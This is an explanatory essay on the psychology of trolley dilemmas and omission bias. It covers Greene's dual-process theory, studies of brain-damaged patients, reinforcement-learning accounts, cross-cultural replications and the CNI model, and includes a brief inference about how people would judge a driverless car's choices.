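The 2001 definition of a personal dilemma does not mention pushing or touching, so using a lever to drop the man off the footbridge would seem to be just as personal as pushing him. But Cushman, Young and Hauser's participants judged the push more harshly than the lever. This difference could have several explanations, because people who push are usually close to their victim, touch him and use their own strength.

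In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of personal force, which comes from the agent's own muscles, from the effects of contact and closeness. Someone who pushes a victim with a long pole uses personal force without touching him, while someone who stands beside the victim and opens a trapdoor with a switch is close to him but uses no personal force. The first pair of experiments showed that personal force affects moral judgement and that contact or closeness did not fully explain this effect.

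Another pair of experiments examined whether it matters that the agent intends the harm. Marginal Revolution's *Trolley problems and experimental ethics* (2009) describes one of them, in which students judged a man named Joe. In one version, Joe deliberately pushes someone off a bridge to reach a switch and save five people. In another, he accidentally knocks the person off on his way to the switch. In a third, he kills the person by diverting a trolley. The students judged Joe most harshly for the deliberate push.

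The researchers found that personal force, meaning the use of one's muscles, made a killing seem worse only if the agent intended the harm. This would help to explain why people accept turning the trolley in the loop case, where the bystander only has to throw a switch. Intention can still matter without personal force, because Cushman and his colleagues' participants also distinguished between means and side effects in the lever cases.

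Some people may refuse to push because they doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley. The researchers therefore also developed a way to account for what participants would expect to happen in real life. They left open exactly what counts as personal force, including whether it has to be continuous, as in a push.

Joe acts in every version of the story, so the experiments show why some harmful acts seem worse than others, but they do not compare acts with omissions.

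### Patients who approve of the push

A brain region may be active during a judgement without helping to produce it, just as a car's temperature gauge rises when the engine works hard but doesn't help the car run. Researchers can get better evidence by studying people who have lost the use of a region through injury or disease. If these patients judge differently from other people only on the kind of dilemma that the theory predicts, the region probably contributes to those judgements.

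The most important patients for Greene's theory have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the front of the brain. Earlier studies had found that such patients often make poor decisions in everyday life, though they do well on standard tests of reasoning. They seem to lack the feelings that guide other people's choices. The 2001 scans had missed part of this area because the researchers could not get usable images of the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with it.

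Michael Koenigs and colleagues published a study of these patients in 2007, and so did Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* reproduces one of the dilemmas that Koenigs's team used. Terrorists have captured a group of ecologists and eight children in a jungle and plan to kill them all in the morning. One terrorist offers to help you and the children escape if you first kill a fellow hostage whom he dislikes. If you refuse, all the hostages will die.

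Greene and Young report that the patients made up to five times as many utilitarian judgements about difficult dilemmas as people without the damage. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on such patients, reports that they usually give normal answers to questions about tax fraud and similar offences, so they are not simply more approving of wrongdoing in general. Their answers differ from other people's on personal dilemmas, which they also answer faster.

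Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly from emotional arousal. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin conductance responds more strongly to these dilemmas are less likely to approve of the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage approve of it without showing the usual response beforehand, which suggests that they lack this emotional reaction.

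Greene argues that the patients' utilitarian answers depend as much on their ability to reason as on their loss of emotion. A person who had lost both would give confused answers instead. These patients can still work out that eight children will live if one hostage dies, and on his account they feel little that would stop them from acting on that conclusion.

Other people with blunted emotions give similar answers. In 2005, Mario Mendez and colleagues found that patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that dulls emotion, were unusually likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. But these patients may differ from comparison groups in other ways, since researchers can't assign brain damage or dementia at random. Drug studies avoid this problem. Greene and Young cite one in which citalopram, an antidepressant that heightens emotional reactions in the short term, led to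 more deontological judgements. Lorazepam, which reduces anxiety, had the opposite effect.

Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect and make people less utilitarian. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for remembering past events and imagining new ones. These patients approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people did, and showed stronger emotional arousal.

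The hippocampal patients are also a puzzle for Greene's theory. If picturing the push helps turn people against it, people who have trouble picturing anything should object to it less. Greene and Young call the result surprising but think the theory can explain it. They suggest that the patients may be unable to imagine the whole situation and therefore rely on their feelings about the type of action. That is possible, but a theory that can explain either result gains little support from this one. Another study of patients with memory loss found no such effect.

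The ultimatum game adds a further complication. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who felt little anger at an unfair offer should accept it, since a small sum is better than none. Yet patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation based on changed emotional responses cannot account for both findings. It also points out that the game involved real money, whereas the dilemmas only asked people what somebody ought to do. Greene and Young think the damaged region normally combines different feelings and values into one decision. Without it, they suggest, patients in the game may fall back on a rule of treating others as others treat them.

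The patient studies are therefore good evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps produce the usual rejection of personal harm, but weaker evidence that it does so simply by supplying emotion.

### Dual-process theory

Greene states the theory in two parts. Automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgements. Controlled cognitive processes drive characteristically utilitarian ones.

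According to the theory, people can see in both Switch and Footbridge that five deaths are worse than one. In Switch, the harmful action arouses little emotion, so people usually judge by this reasoning. In Footbridge, the thought of pushing someone sets off a strong negative reaction that usually outweighs this reasoning. The minority who approve of the push either override the reaction or feel it less.

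Greene compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings such as "portrait" or "landscape" quickly produce a good picture if the scene is of a kind the manufacturer anticipated. In manual mode, the photographer can adjust the camera to any scene, but this takes time and effort. Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making* explains that emotional responses, shaped by biology and social experience, are like the automatic settings, while reasoning is like manual mode. A good photographer needs both and has to know when to use each.

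Greene came to think the camera comparison was misleading in one respect. A camera in manual mode does not use its automatic settings, but people seem to need some emotion even when they are calculating. "Reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals", he told Harvard Magazine. In a study published in 2010, he and a colleague scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas that varied in the number of lives at stake and the chance of saving them. Nearly everyone would sacrifice one person when 40 others had a 95% chance of dying, but opinion was split when 15 others had a 50% chance. While weighing these options, participants used brain areas that also register the value of food and money.

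A later experiment suggests how the two processes might combine. Greene and Young report that amygdala activity tracked how upsetting people found a harmful action. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was most active when people had to reach an overall judgement, and less active when they only reported their feelings or only compared the outcomes. On this account, the amygdala produces an initial reaction against the push, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weighs that reaction against the value of saving more people.

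Dual-process theory does not include an account of what triggers the emotional reaction, which could be personal force combined with intention or something else about the push. Greene therefore points out that the theory could be entirely right even if the 2001 distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas were entirely wrong. The distinction could also be right and the theory wrong, since a single process could in principle take account of both the number of lives and how personal the harm is.

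The theory allows that some deontological judgements are not emotional. It describes what usually happens when people face cases like Footbridge, but someone may refuse to push after thinking carefully about rights. The 2001 article also says that emotion alone does not determine how people judge these dilemmas.

Greene says our emotions "do a lot of good" but can lead us astray in situations for which they are not suited, and he thinks we rely on them too readily. That last opinion goes beyond what the scans and answer times showed. In 2001, he and his colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and said they had not shown that any action or judgement was right or wrong.

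## Can dual-process theory explain why acting seems worse than not acting?

Greene's theory explains why people who would throw the switch refuse to push the man. But throwing and pushing are both acts, so the theory does not yet explain why holding a swimmer's head under water seems worse than leaving the swimmer to drown. It needs the further claim that harmful acts set off the automatic emotional response, while harmful omissions set it off weakly or not at all.

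People can usually say that they distinguish acts from omissions, so they may instead be deliberately applying a rule that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The asymmetry would then come from controlled reasoning, which Greene links to utilitarian judgements.

### Scanning people as they judge omissions

Borg and colleagues (2006) found that brain areas linked to explicit reasoning were more active when people considered an active harm alongside a passive one than when they considered two active harms. People could have been reasoning in order to apply a rule, or they could equally have been resisting an automatic feeling that the act was worse. In *Judgment before principle* (2011), Cushman, Murray and colleagues, including Greene, tried to find out which explanation was correct.

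Thirty-five people read 24 short stories in a scanner. In each story, somebody knowingly caused harm or let it happen. Every story had an active and a passive version, but each participant saw only one of them. The last screen showed what the person had done, and participants then rated how wrong it was from 1 to 5.

If people apply a rule that excuses omissions, those who treat acts and omissions most differently should show the most activity in the brain's control regions when they judge an omission. If the difference is automatic, people who treat the two alike should show the most activity, because they have to reason their way to condemning an omission.

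On average, participants rated acts 0.30 points worse than omissions. As they read what the person had done, nine brain areas were more active for omissions than for acts, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, and none was more active for acts. Participants whose brain activity rose more for omissions tended to have a smaller gap between their ratings of acts and omissions. We would expect this if the asymmetry is automatic and some people use reasoning to overcome it.

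But the evidence is not strong. The researchers had to leave six people out of the brain analysis, and the link between activity and ratings was significant in only two of the nine areas, with a correlation of −0.39 in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The link ran in the same direction in all nine areas, but the measurements came from the same 29 people, so they are not independent. And as with the crying-baby scans, the extra activity may have followed people's judgements instead of producing them.

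A later study of electrical activity in the brain, *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, gave mixed results. One signal linked to cognitive control was largest when people considered allowing harm. But people also answered dilemmas about allowing harm faster than dilemmas about doing harm, which is unexpected if allowing harm required more reasoning.

If Cushman and colleagues are right, the rule people quote may only describe a pattern their feelings already follow. Reasoning would still matter, because it would lead some people to condemn omissions. Brown University (2011) reported that Cushman compared the extra thought needed to judge passive harm to checking a car's blind spot. He accepted that people who gave it that thought might still conclude that active harm is worse.

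### Stored values and expected consequences

Calling a response automatic does not explain why acts trigger it and omissions don't. Cushman (2013) also thought it misleading to call one process emotional and the other rational. Weighing lives takes some emotion, as Greene came to think, and recoiling from a push requires recognising it as a push. Cushman (2013) and *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) therefore turned to research on reinforcement learning, which studies how animals, people and computer programs learn from reward and punishment.

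This research distinguishes two ways of valuing an action. In model-based evaluation, a person works out what each option would lead to and picks the one with the best expected results. In model-free evaluation, the person relies on a value stored from past experience with that kind of action, without considering what it will lead to this time. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing when it is full, because the good value it has stored for pressing does not depend on whether it is hungry.

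To see how a stored value builds up, suppose a child has no feeling either way about pushing people. The child pushes a playmate, who screams, and an adult gets angry. If this outcome has a value of −10 and the stored value was 0, the experience was 10 worse than expected. The brain corrects the stored value by some fraction of that error. If the fraction is a half, the value falls to −5. After a second push with the same result it falls to −7.5, then to −8.75, and so on towards −10. People can also learn by watching others or being told what happens, so pushing someone off a bridge can have a negative stored value even for people who have never done it.

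According to Cushman, when an action keeps leading to punishment, the brain mainly learns that the action is bad, not that doing nothing is good. Standing still and letting harm happen therefore sets off no strong learned warning. To see that the omission was harmful, an observer has to use model-based evaluation to work out what would have happened otherwise.

The table gives an invented example in which each death has a value of −1 and using violence on somebody has a stored value of −10. It adds the two values, as Crockett's account does.

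| Choice | Stored value | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | −10 | −1 | −11 |
| Stand still on the footbridge | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Throw the switch | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Hold a swimmer's head under water | −10 | −1 | −11 |
| Leave a swimmer to drown | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Counting deaths alone favours the push, which scores −1 against −5. The stored value reverses this, and with these numbers pushing would come out ahead only if it saved at least 12 people. Throwing the switch has no history of bad outcomes, so the choice depends only on the number of deaths. In the last two rows one person dies either way, so the difference between the act and the omission comes entirely from the stored value.

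Crockett adds a reflex against acting in general, which occurs whenever a bad outcome is expected. If this reflex lowered the score of every harmful act in the table by another 1, throwing the switch would score −2, which is still better than −5 for doing nothing. But if one person would die whatever the agent did, the reflex would favour doing nothing.

The model-free and model-based account, described on Greene's website as "an important development", fits pushing better than it fits many of the stories used to study omission bias. Recommending a salad dressing does not usually lead to distress or punishment, but people still judged the tennis player more harshly for recommending it than for keeping quiet. Cushman suggests that goals, as well as movements, can acquire stored values, so that setting out to harm a person feels bad whatever the method. He uses this idea to explain why people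 object more to harm used as a means. It is less helpful in the tennis player's case, because he wants his rival to fall ill even when he says nothing. Cushman would have to add that the goal triggers the bad feeling only, or mainly, when somebody acts on it.

### Pretending to hurt somebody

If people store a bad value for an action itself, they should dislike performing it even when they know that nobody will be hurt. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this on 108 volunteers in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Some had to hit an experimenter's fake shin, a plastic pipe under his trouser leg, with a hammer, smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a replica handgun in the experimenter's face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a lifelike baby doll against a table. Others watched somebody else do these things, and the rest made similar movements that did not mimic violence, such as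 cutting a cardboard loaf.

The researchers measured the resistance of volunteers' blood vessels to blood flow. This resistance tends to increase under unpleasant stress. Just before the actions, it had risen by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a pretend attack, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something harmless. Imagining an injury doesn't easily explain the difference between performing and watching an attack, since the people watching could imagine it too. However, those two groups reported similar levels of negative feeling afterwards, and the researchers had no usable physical measurements for 33 people.

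Volunteers with stronger physical reactions were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32). But in another experiment, the researchers found a similar link with people's reactions to counting backwards in sevens. Some of the link may therefore reflect how strongly a person reacts to any stress, rather than a specific dislike of violence.

In *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) proposed that our dislike of performing a harmful act also influences how we judge other people who do it. To separate this from concern for the victim, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguished aversion to actions from aversion to their outcomes. Cushman describes studies that asked people how upset they would be if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife, which hurts nobody, or saw a footballer break his leg, which requires no action from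 them. Dislike of harmless but violent-looking actions strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person for several, even when the sets of questions were asked two years apart. Distress at injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

These results support the idea that people dislike violent actions as such. They are only indirect evidence about omissions, because nobody in the hammer experiment pretended to withhold help.

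*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) found that people were more willing to kill one person to save many when they had to act in a virtual reality simulation than when they only gave a judgement, even though their hearts beat faster. *Simulating Moral Actions* reported the same tendency when people used a device that felt like a human body. These results are surprising if going through the motions of a push arouses a strong aversion, since we might then expect fewer people to do it. Perhaps people in a simulation can see the victims, and the thought of watching them die outweighs the dislike of pushing.

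### Can experience change these judgements?

The model-free account predicts that people with different experiences of an action will judge it differently. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 realistic dilemmas and told them the outcome after each choice. Weighing costs and benefits always led to good results for some participants, while following a moral rule always did for others.

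People did learn. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% among those for whom it worked, and fell from 56% to 44% among the others. But they seem to have learned mainly what to expect. In the second experiment, their experience had no significant effect on how they felt about imagined actions that look harmful but aren't, such as firing a prop gun. In statistical models fitted to each person's choices, model-free learning was the best explanation for only 10 to 13% of participants.

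This counts against the idea that stored values change quickly, but 13 imaginary outcomes may be too few to alter a feeling that somebody has had since childhood. Cushman proposed a more direct test for future research. If the feeling depends on past experience, pushing somebody with your hands should seem worse than pushing them equally hard with your buttocks, because people seldom use their buttocks to attack each other.

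### An alarm that checks plans

In his book *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene suggests that people's objection to the push comes from an evolved automatic response. Once our ancestors could plan ahead, they could also plan murder. In a group whose members take revenge, casual violence is dangerous for the attacker too, so an automatic response that discouraged it would have been useful. Greene calls his theory the modular myopia hypothesis because he thinks this response is sensitive to only part of what a person plans to do.

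Greene borrows from John Mikhail the idea that people represent an action as a chain of events, starting with a body movement and ending with the goal. In Footbridge, the agent's hands move, the man falls, his body blocks the trolley and the five survive. In Switch, the hands move, the trolley turns and the five survive, but the one man's death is on a side branch. He proposes that the alarm checks only the main chain, since any action has too many side effects to follow. This is why it detects the harm in Footbridge but misses it in Switch.

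An omission usually has no chain to check, because no movement starts one. Greene adds that at any moment there are infinitely many things a person is not doing, and no brain could keep track of them all. He describes an experiment by Cushman, Roman Feiman and Susan Carey in which six-month-old infants watched somebody repeatedly choose a blue mug over mugs of other colours. When that person then chose a different colour, the infants looked longer, which suggests surprise. Other infants saw the person repeatedly not choose the blue mug, and showed no surprise when the person then took it. This suggests that infants find it easier to understand what somebody does than what they don't do, but it isn't evidence about moral judgement.

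Greene developed the theory partly to explain the loop case, in which the man's body has to stop the trolley. In his sample, 81% approved of turning the trolley there, compared with 87% in Switch and 31% in Footbridge. He argues that turning the trolley away from the five already looks like a complete plan, so the alarm is not triggered by the fact that the trolley would come round again if the man were not there.

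Another of his cases is harder to explain in this way. Joe can throw a switch that sends a second trolley into a man, and the collision triggers a sensor that cuts the power and saves the five. Hitting the man is a necessary step in the only chain that leads to the goal, so the alarm should go off, yet 86% approved. Greene suggests that the alarm may also respond to personal force, which Joe does not use.

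Greene cites the experiment with the hammer and the doll as support, because people reacted to violence they knew was fake and reacted more when they performed it themselves. But "Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Disquisitions*, 2014) questions whether he predicted these results or picked ones that fitted, and the experiment did appear before the book. Greene's main evidence that the alarm ignores side branches is the loop case. He calls this evidence preliminary, and the loop case is one of the cases he built the theory to explain.

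### What would this mean for a machine?

The works by Cushman, Crockett and Greene described here do not say how people would judge a machine, so what follows is an inference from their theories. *Simulating Murder* comes closest, noting that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb may arouse no aversion because neither action looks or feels like violence.

Suppose a driverless car turns towards one pedestrian to avoid five. The theories concern the observer's feelings, so it doesn't matter that the car has none. The observer has probably never learned to dread what a car's software does, and nobody is pushed by hand. The observer should therefore rely mostly on the number of deaths, as in the table's row for throwing the switch, and approve of the turn more readily than of a push. The observer should also see less difference between a car that turns and kills somebody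 and one that lets somebody die than between drowning a swimmer and leaving one to drown.

The theories give much less reason to expect a difference between the car and a person who throws a switch, because that person doesn't push anybody either. They also don't imply that observers will treat a machine's acts and omissions exactly alike, because someone who thinks the car caused one death and merely failed to prevent another can judge the first more harshly without feeling alarm.

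A robot that pushed a man off a footbridge with its arms might arouse more aversion, because the push would look like ordinary violence. The size of the increase is uncertain, since volunteers who only watched a pretend attack reacted hardly more strongly than those who cut a cardboard loaf.

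## Have Greene's findings held up?

The theories about stored values and alarms build on Greene's experiments, so any weakness in the experiments affects those theories too. Since 2001, other researchers have reanalysed his data, tested his claims on tens of thousands of people and questioned what his dilemmas measure. Several findings have held up, but Greene has abandoned one of his theory's best-known ideas, that people reach deontological answers quickly and utilitarian ones slowly.

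### Do utilitarian answers take longer?

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) looked at the dilemmas one by one and found that a few of them produced the whole effect. In those dilemmas the harm served no good purpose, and fewer than 5% of participants approved of it. Participants rejected it quickly, which lowered the average rejection time.

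Suppose people take 7 seconds to either approve or reject the act in a real dilemma, but only 4 seconds to reject a murder that would help nobody. If half of all rejections come from pointless murders, rejections will average 5.5 seconds and approvals 7, even though neither answer is faster in a real dilemma. When McGuire and colleagues left out the one-sided cases, people were no slower to approve than to reject, but they were slower over personal dilemmas than impersonal ones.

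Greene called this "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and accepted that the 2001 answer times gave his theory no support. He argued that the theory still stood, because the later scans, the studies of patients and the experiment with the stream of digits did not depend on the faulty cases. He also looked again at the digit experiment to see why utilitarian answers are not slower. Without the extra task, participants who often gave utilitarian answers were faster at giving them than deontological ones, while those who seldom did were slower. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up people who favour utilitarian answers.

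A simpler possibility is that people give their usual answer faster than an unusual one. Baron and Gürçay proposed in 2017 that people are aware of both the five lives and the wrongness of the harm from the start, and weigh one against the other. On this account, people should be slowest when the two are evenly balanced, whichever answer they give. Baron and Gürçay reviewed the response-time studies and found no convincing evidence that people first reach a deontological answer and then slowly override it.

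However, averages can hide differences. Researchers reanalysed responses to a set of dilemmas, each with a personal and an impersonal version. They found more very slow answers among people who approved of a personal killing than among those who rejected it. This is some evidence that approving can involve a struggle, but not that the struggle is between emotion and reasoning.

The original dilemmas had another weakness. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to classify the cases that Koenigs's team had adapted from Greene's for its study of brain-damaged patients. The philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 45% of the impersonal cases and 48% of the personal ones. Greene's later work concentrated on dilemmas that do divide people. He also points out that the patients' answers differed consistently from other people's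 across individual cases, so a few bad dilemmas can't explain the patient results, although they did explain the answer times.

### Do people have to think before they give a utilitarian answer?

If utilitarian answers correct an emotional first reaction, people who have no chance to think should seldom give them. Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this in *The intuitive greater good* by asking participants for two answers to each dilemma. Participants had to give the first answer quickly while holding other information in memory. They then saw the dilemma again and answered with no time limit.

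In about 74% of cases, people gave the utilitarian answer both times. They switched from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one in about 11%, and kept a deontological answer in 10%. So in about seven out of eight cases that ended with a utilitarian answer, people had started with it. Bago and De Neys concluded that corrections occurred but were "the exception rather than the rule".

About 85% of the final answers in this experiment were utilitarian, but only 31% of Greene's sample approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, so the experiment's dilemmas must have provoked much less resistance than Footbridge does. People who feel a stronger aversion might need more thought to overcome it. Still, the theory was supposed to apply to difficult dilemmas in general. *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*, a set of lecture notes, cites an experiment by Rosas and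 Aguilar-Pardo in which extreme time pressure made deontological answers less common, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

Trémolière and Bonnefon found that a demanding memory task made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but made no difference when the sacrifice would save 500. They took this as support for Greene, since it takes little effort to see that 500 lives outweigh one. Gawronski and Beer interpreted the results differently. With an easy memory task, people were about as willing to kill one person to save five as to save 500, and the number of lives affected their answers only when the task was demanding. If counting lives takes effort, the demanding task should have made the number matter less. Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither a mental load nor a time limit changed how many gave the utilitarian answer.

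A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In some, researchers distracted people, hurried them or tired them out beforehand, for example by keeping them awake. In others, they encouraged people to think by telling them to take their time or giving them puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Greene's theory predicts that people who can think more will make more utilitarian judgements. The average effect was in this direction but very small (g = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12) and narrowly missed statistical significance. If judgements followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with more opportunity to think would be more utilitarian than a randomly chosen person with less about 52% of the time.

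Studies that used only personal dilemmas gave Greene no more support, with an average of 0.03. Small studies with unwelcome results also seemed to have gone unpublished. One correction for this lowered the average to −0.02 and another lowered it to −0.11, although the second method tends to overcorrect.

Many of the studies were small, and nearly half did not check whether they had changed how much people thought. Among those that checked and reported success, the average was slightly higher, at 0.11, and statistically significant. A defender of the theory might therefore blame the methods, but methods too poor to provide evidence against the theory cannot provide evidence for it either. The meta-analysis covered what people judged but not how quickly they did so, so it leaves open whether distraction slows utilitarian answers, as Greene's digit experiment suggested.

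### Do utilitarian answers show concern for the greater good?

Even if reasoning did lead people to sacrifice one person for five, the reasoning might not be utilitarian. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that people who approve of the push nearly always call it permissible rather than required when they can choose between the two. A utilitarian has to call it required. Greene asked whether the push is "appropriate", which could mean either. Kahane also doubts that these people want to do as much good as possible. They may only think that five deaths are a strong enough reason to break a rule, and he predicted that hardly any of them would push a man to save two.

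Kahane also argued that psychologists had confused utilitarian answers with counterintuitive ones. In Footbridge the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive, because most people's first thought is that pushing is wrong. But sometimes the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one, as when someone refuses to tell a kind lie that would hurt nobody. Kahane and his colleagues scanned people as they made both kinds of judgement, and found similar brain activity for counterintuitive judgements whether they were utilitarian or deontological. This suggests that the effort Greene saw on his scans came from resisting an intuition and had little to do with adding up lives.

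Greene can answer part of this, since he classifies judgements by their conclusions and not by people's reasons. But he also claims that weighing costs and benefits produces these conclusions, and that claim depends on what people are thinking. Kahane considers Greene's model misleading even for trolley cases. He sees even less support for extending it to moral judgement in general, because almost all the evidence comes from one unusual area of morality.

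Personality studies raise a related doubt. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, note that people with strong psychopathic traits tend to give more utilitarian answers. This is probably because they care less about causing harm, rather than because they care more than others about everyone's well-being. In later experiments, Kahane and his colleagues found that people who approved of sacrificing one person did not show more impartial concern for others, and tended to be more lenient about plain wrongdoing.

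Greene and several colleagues replied in 2018 using process dissociation, which adds dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than it prevents. Someone who would kill in these cases too is untroubled by killing, while someone who would kill only when it saves more lives is paying attention to the outcome. They separated these two tendencies, also looked at how professional philosophers judged the cases, and concluded that utilitarian answers do reflect concern for the greater good. The two sides' findings are compatible if some people who give such answers are moved by the five lives and others are little troubled by the one death.

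### Do people in other countries judge the same way?

Most of the early participants were American, many of them students. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected answers to Switch, the loop case and Footbridge from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch, less willing in the loop case and least willing in Footbridge. Approval rates for each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. People tended to reject the sacrifices more in societies where it is hard to leave old friends and partners for new ones. Awad and colleagues suggested that refusing to sacrifice anyone shows others that a person is a safe companion, which would matter more where relationships are hard to replace.

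The participants were internet volunteers and do not represent their countries. But because the order was the same across 42 countries, it is unlikely to depend on a local custom or religious teaching. The shared order doesn't show which psychological process produces it.

Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments on personal force in 45 countries. In Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people judged a killing more harshly when the agent used his own muscles. Greene had also found that personal force matters only when the agent intends the harm. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in Western countries, but elsewhere the result depended on which participants they excluded for reasons such as inattention. They found no strong link between people's judgements and how individualistic or collectivist their culture was.

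None of these comparisons varied whether the harm came from an act or an omission. The evidence on that distinction is older and much more limited. Baron and Miller, for example, found that both Indian and American participants judged harmful actions worse than harmful inaction.

### Separating norms from a preference for inaction

A participant who refuses to push may just prefer to do nothing, since the utilitarian choice in standard dilemmas also requires acting. Gawronski and Ng give the example of a man who is already falling off the footbridge and whose body will stop the trolley. The participant could save him by grabbing his arm, but then the five would die. Someone who follows a norm of protecting others from harm should grab him, while someone who dislikes getting involved will again do nothing.

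The CNI model uses this kind of reversal to estimate three tendencies separately. C is sensitivity to consequences, N is sensitivity to moral norms, and I is a general preference for inaction. Each is a number between 0 and 1. An I value above 0.5 indicates a preference for doing nothing, and a value below 0.5 indicates a preference for acting.

Every dilemma comes in four versions. In one of Gawronski's examples, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student has caught a rare virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student, who would otherwise survive. In the other two, the student will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and only causes severe stomach cramps in the other.

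The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither consequences nor the norm determines the answer, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The table gives the resulting probability of acting in each version, with an invented example in which C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

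| Version | Does acting bring more benefit than cost? | Norm | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give fatal medicine, deadly virus | Yes | Forbids acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 |
| Give fatal medicine, stomach cramps | No | Forbids acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 |
| Send student home, stomach cramps | Yes | Requires acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.79 |
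| Send student home, deadly virus | No | Requires acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.49 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 people deciding whether to give the medicine when the virus is deadly, 30 go by the consequences and give it. Of the other 70, half follow the norm against killing and refuse. Of the remaining 35, 21 (60%) do nothing and 14 act, so 44 people give the medicine. If the virus only causes cramps, the 30 who go by the consequences refuse, and only the 14 give it. When the norm requires action, the 35 who follow norms send the student home instead of refusing, so 35 more people act in each case.

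Researchers work in the other direction, from people's answers to the three numbers. Here, making the virus deadly raises the share who give the medicine from 0.14 to 0.44, so C is 0.30. When acting would do more harm than good, changing the norm from forbidding action to requiring it raises the share who act from 0.14 to 0.49. That difference of 0.35 is (1 − C)N, so N is 0.35 divided by 0.7, or 0.5. The remaining 0.14 gives an I of 0.6. Real answers never fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the values that best fit all four versions, and can check how good the fit is.

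The extra versions can distinguish groups that look the same in a standard dilemma. Suppose one group has a stronger preference for inaction (I = 0.8), another has a stronger attachment to norms (N = 0.75), and both are otherwise like the people in the table. In the first version, which resembles a standard sacrificial dilemma, the probability of acting falls from 0.44 to 0.37 in both groups, so an experimenter who used only standard dilemmas would call both more deontological. In the last version, the group that prefers inaction acts less often than the people in the table (0.42), while the group attached to norms acts more often (about 0.60).

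### What the CNI model has shown, and what critics dispute

Studies that use the model have cast doubt on the idea that thinking makes people utilitarian. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues gave some participants a string of characters to remember while they answered. The task increased the general preference for inaction but did not make people less sensitive to consequences. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, researchers asked people to think about their reasons before they answered. On Greene's theory, this should have made people more sensitive to consequences, but it made them more sensitive to norms. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that it affected neither sensitivity to consequences nor the preference for inaction.

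The wording of the question also matters. According to *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, people asked what they would do preferred inaction more strongly, and were less sensitive to norms, than people asked what was acceptable. Psychologists who treat the two questions as interchangeable may therefore disagree about omission bias simply because they asked different ones.

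Measured values of C and N can be low. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* reported C = 0.12, N = 0.25 and I = 0.45 across all participants. These values imply that about two thirds of the answers depended on neither consequences nor norms, and that participants leaned slightly towards acting. Participants with an internet addiction were less sensitive to norms than the others, but not significantly different in their sensitivity to consequences. On standard dilemmas, their lower sensitivity to norms would have looked like a greater concern for saving lives.

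The preference for inaction is the least reliable of the three measures. When Gawronski and a colleague tested the same people a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms, but only at 0.41 for inaction. A person's inaction score is thus a poor predictor of their score a month later, although averages over large groups can still be informative.

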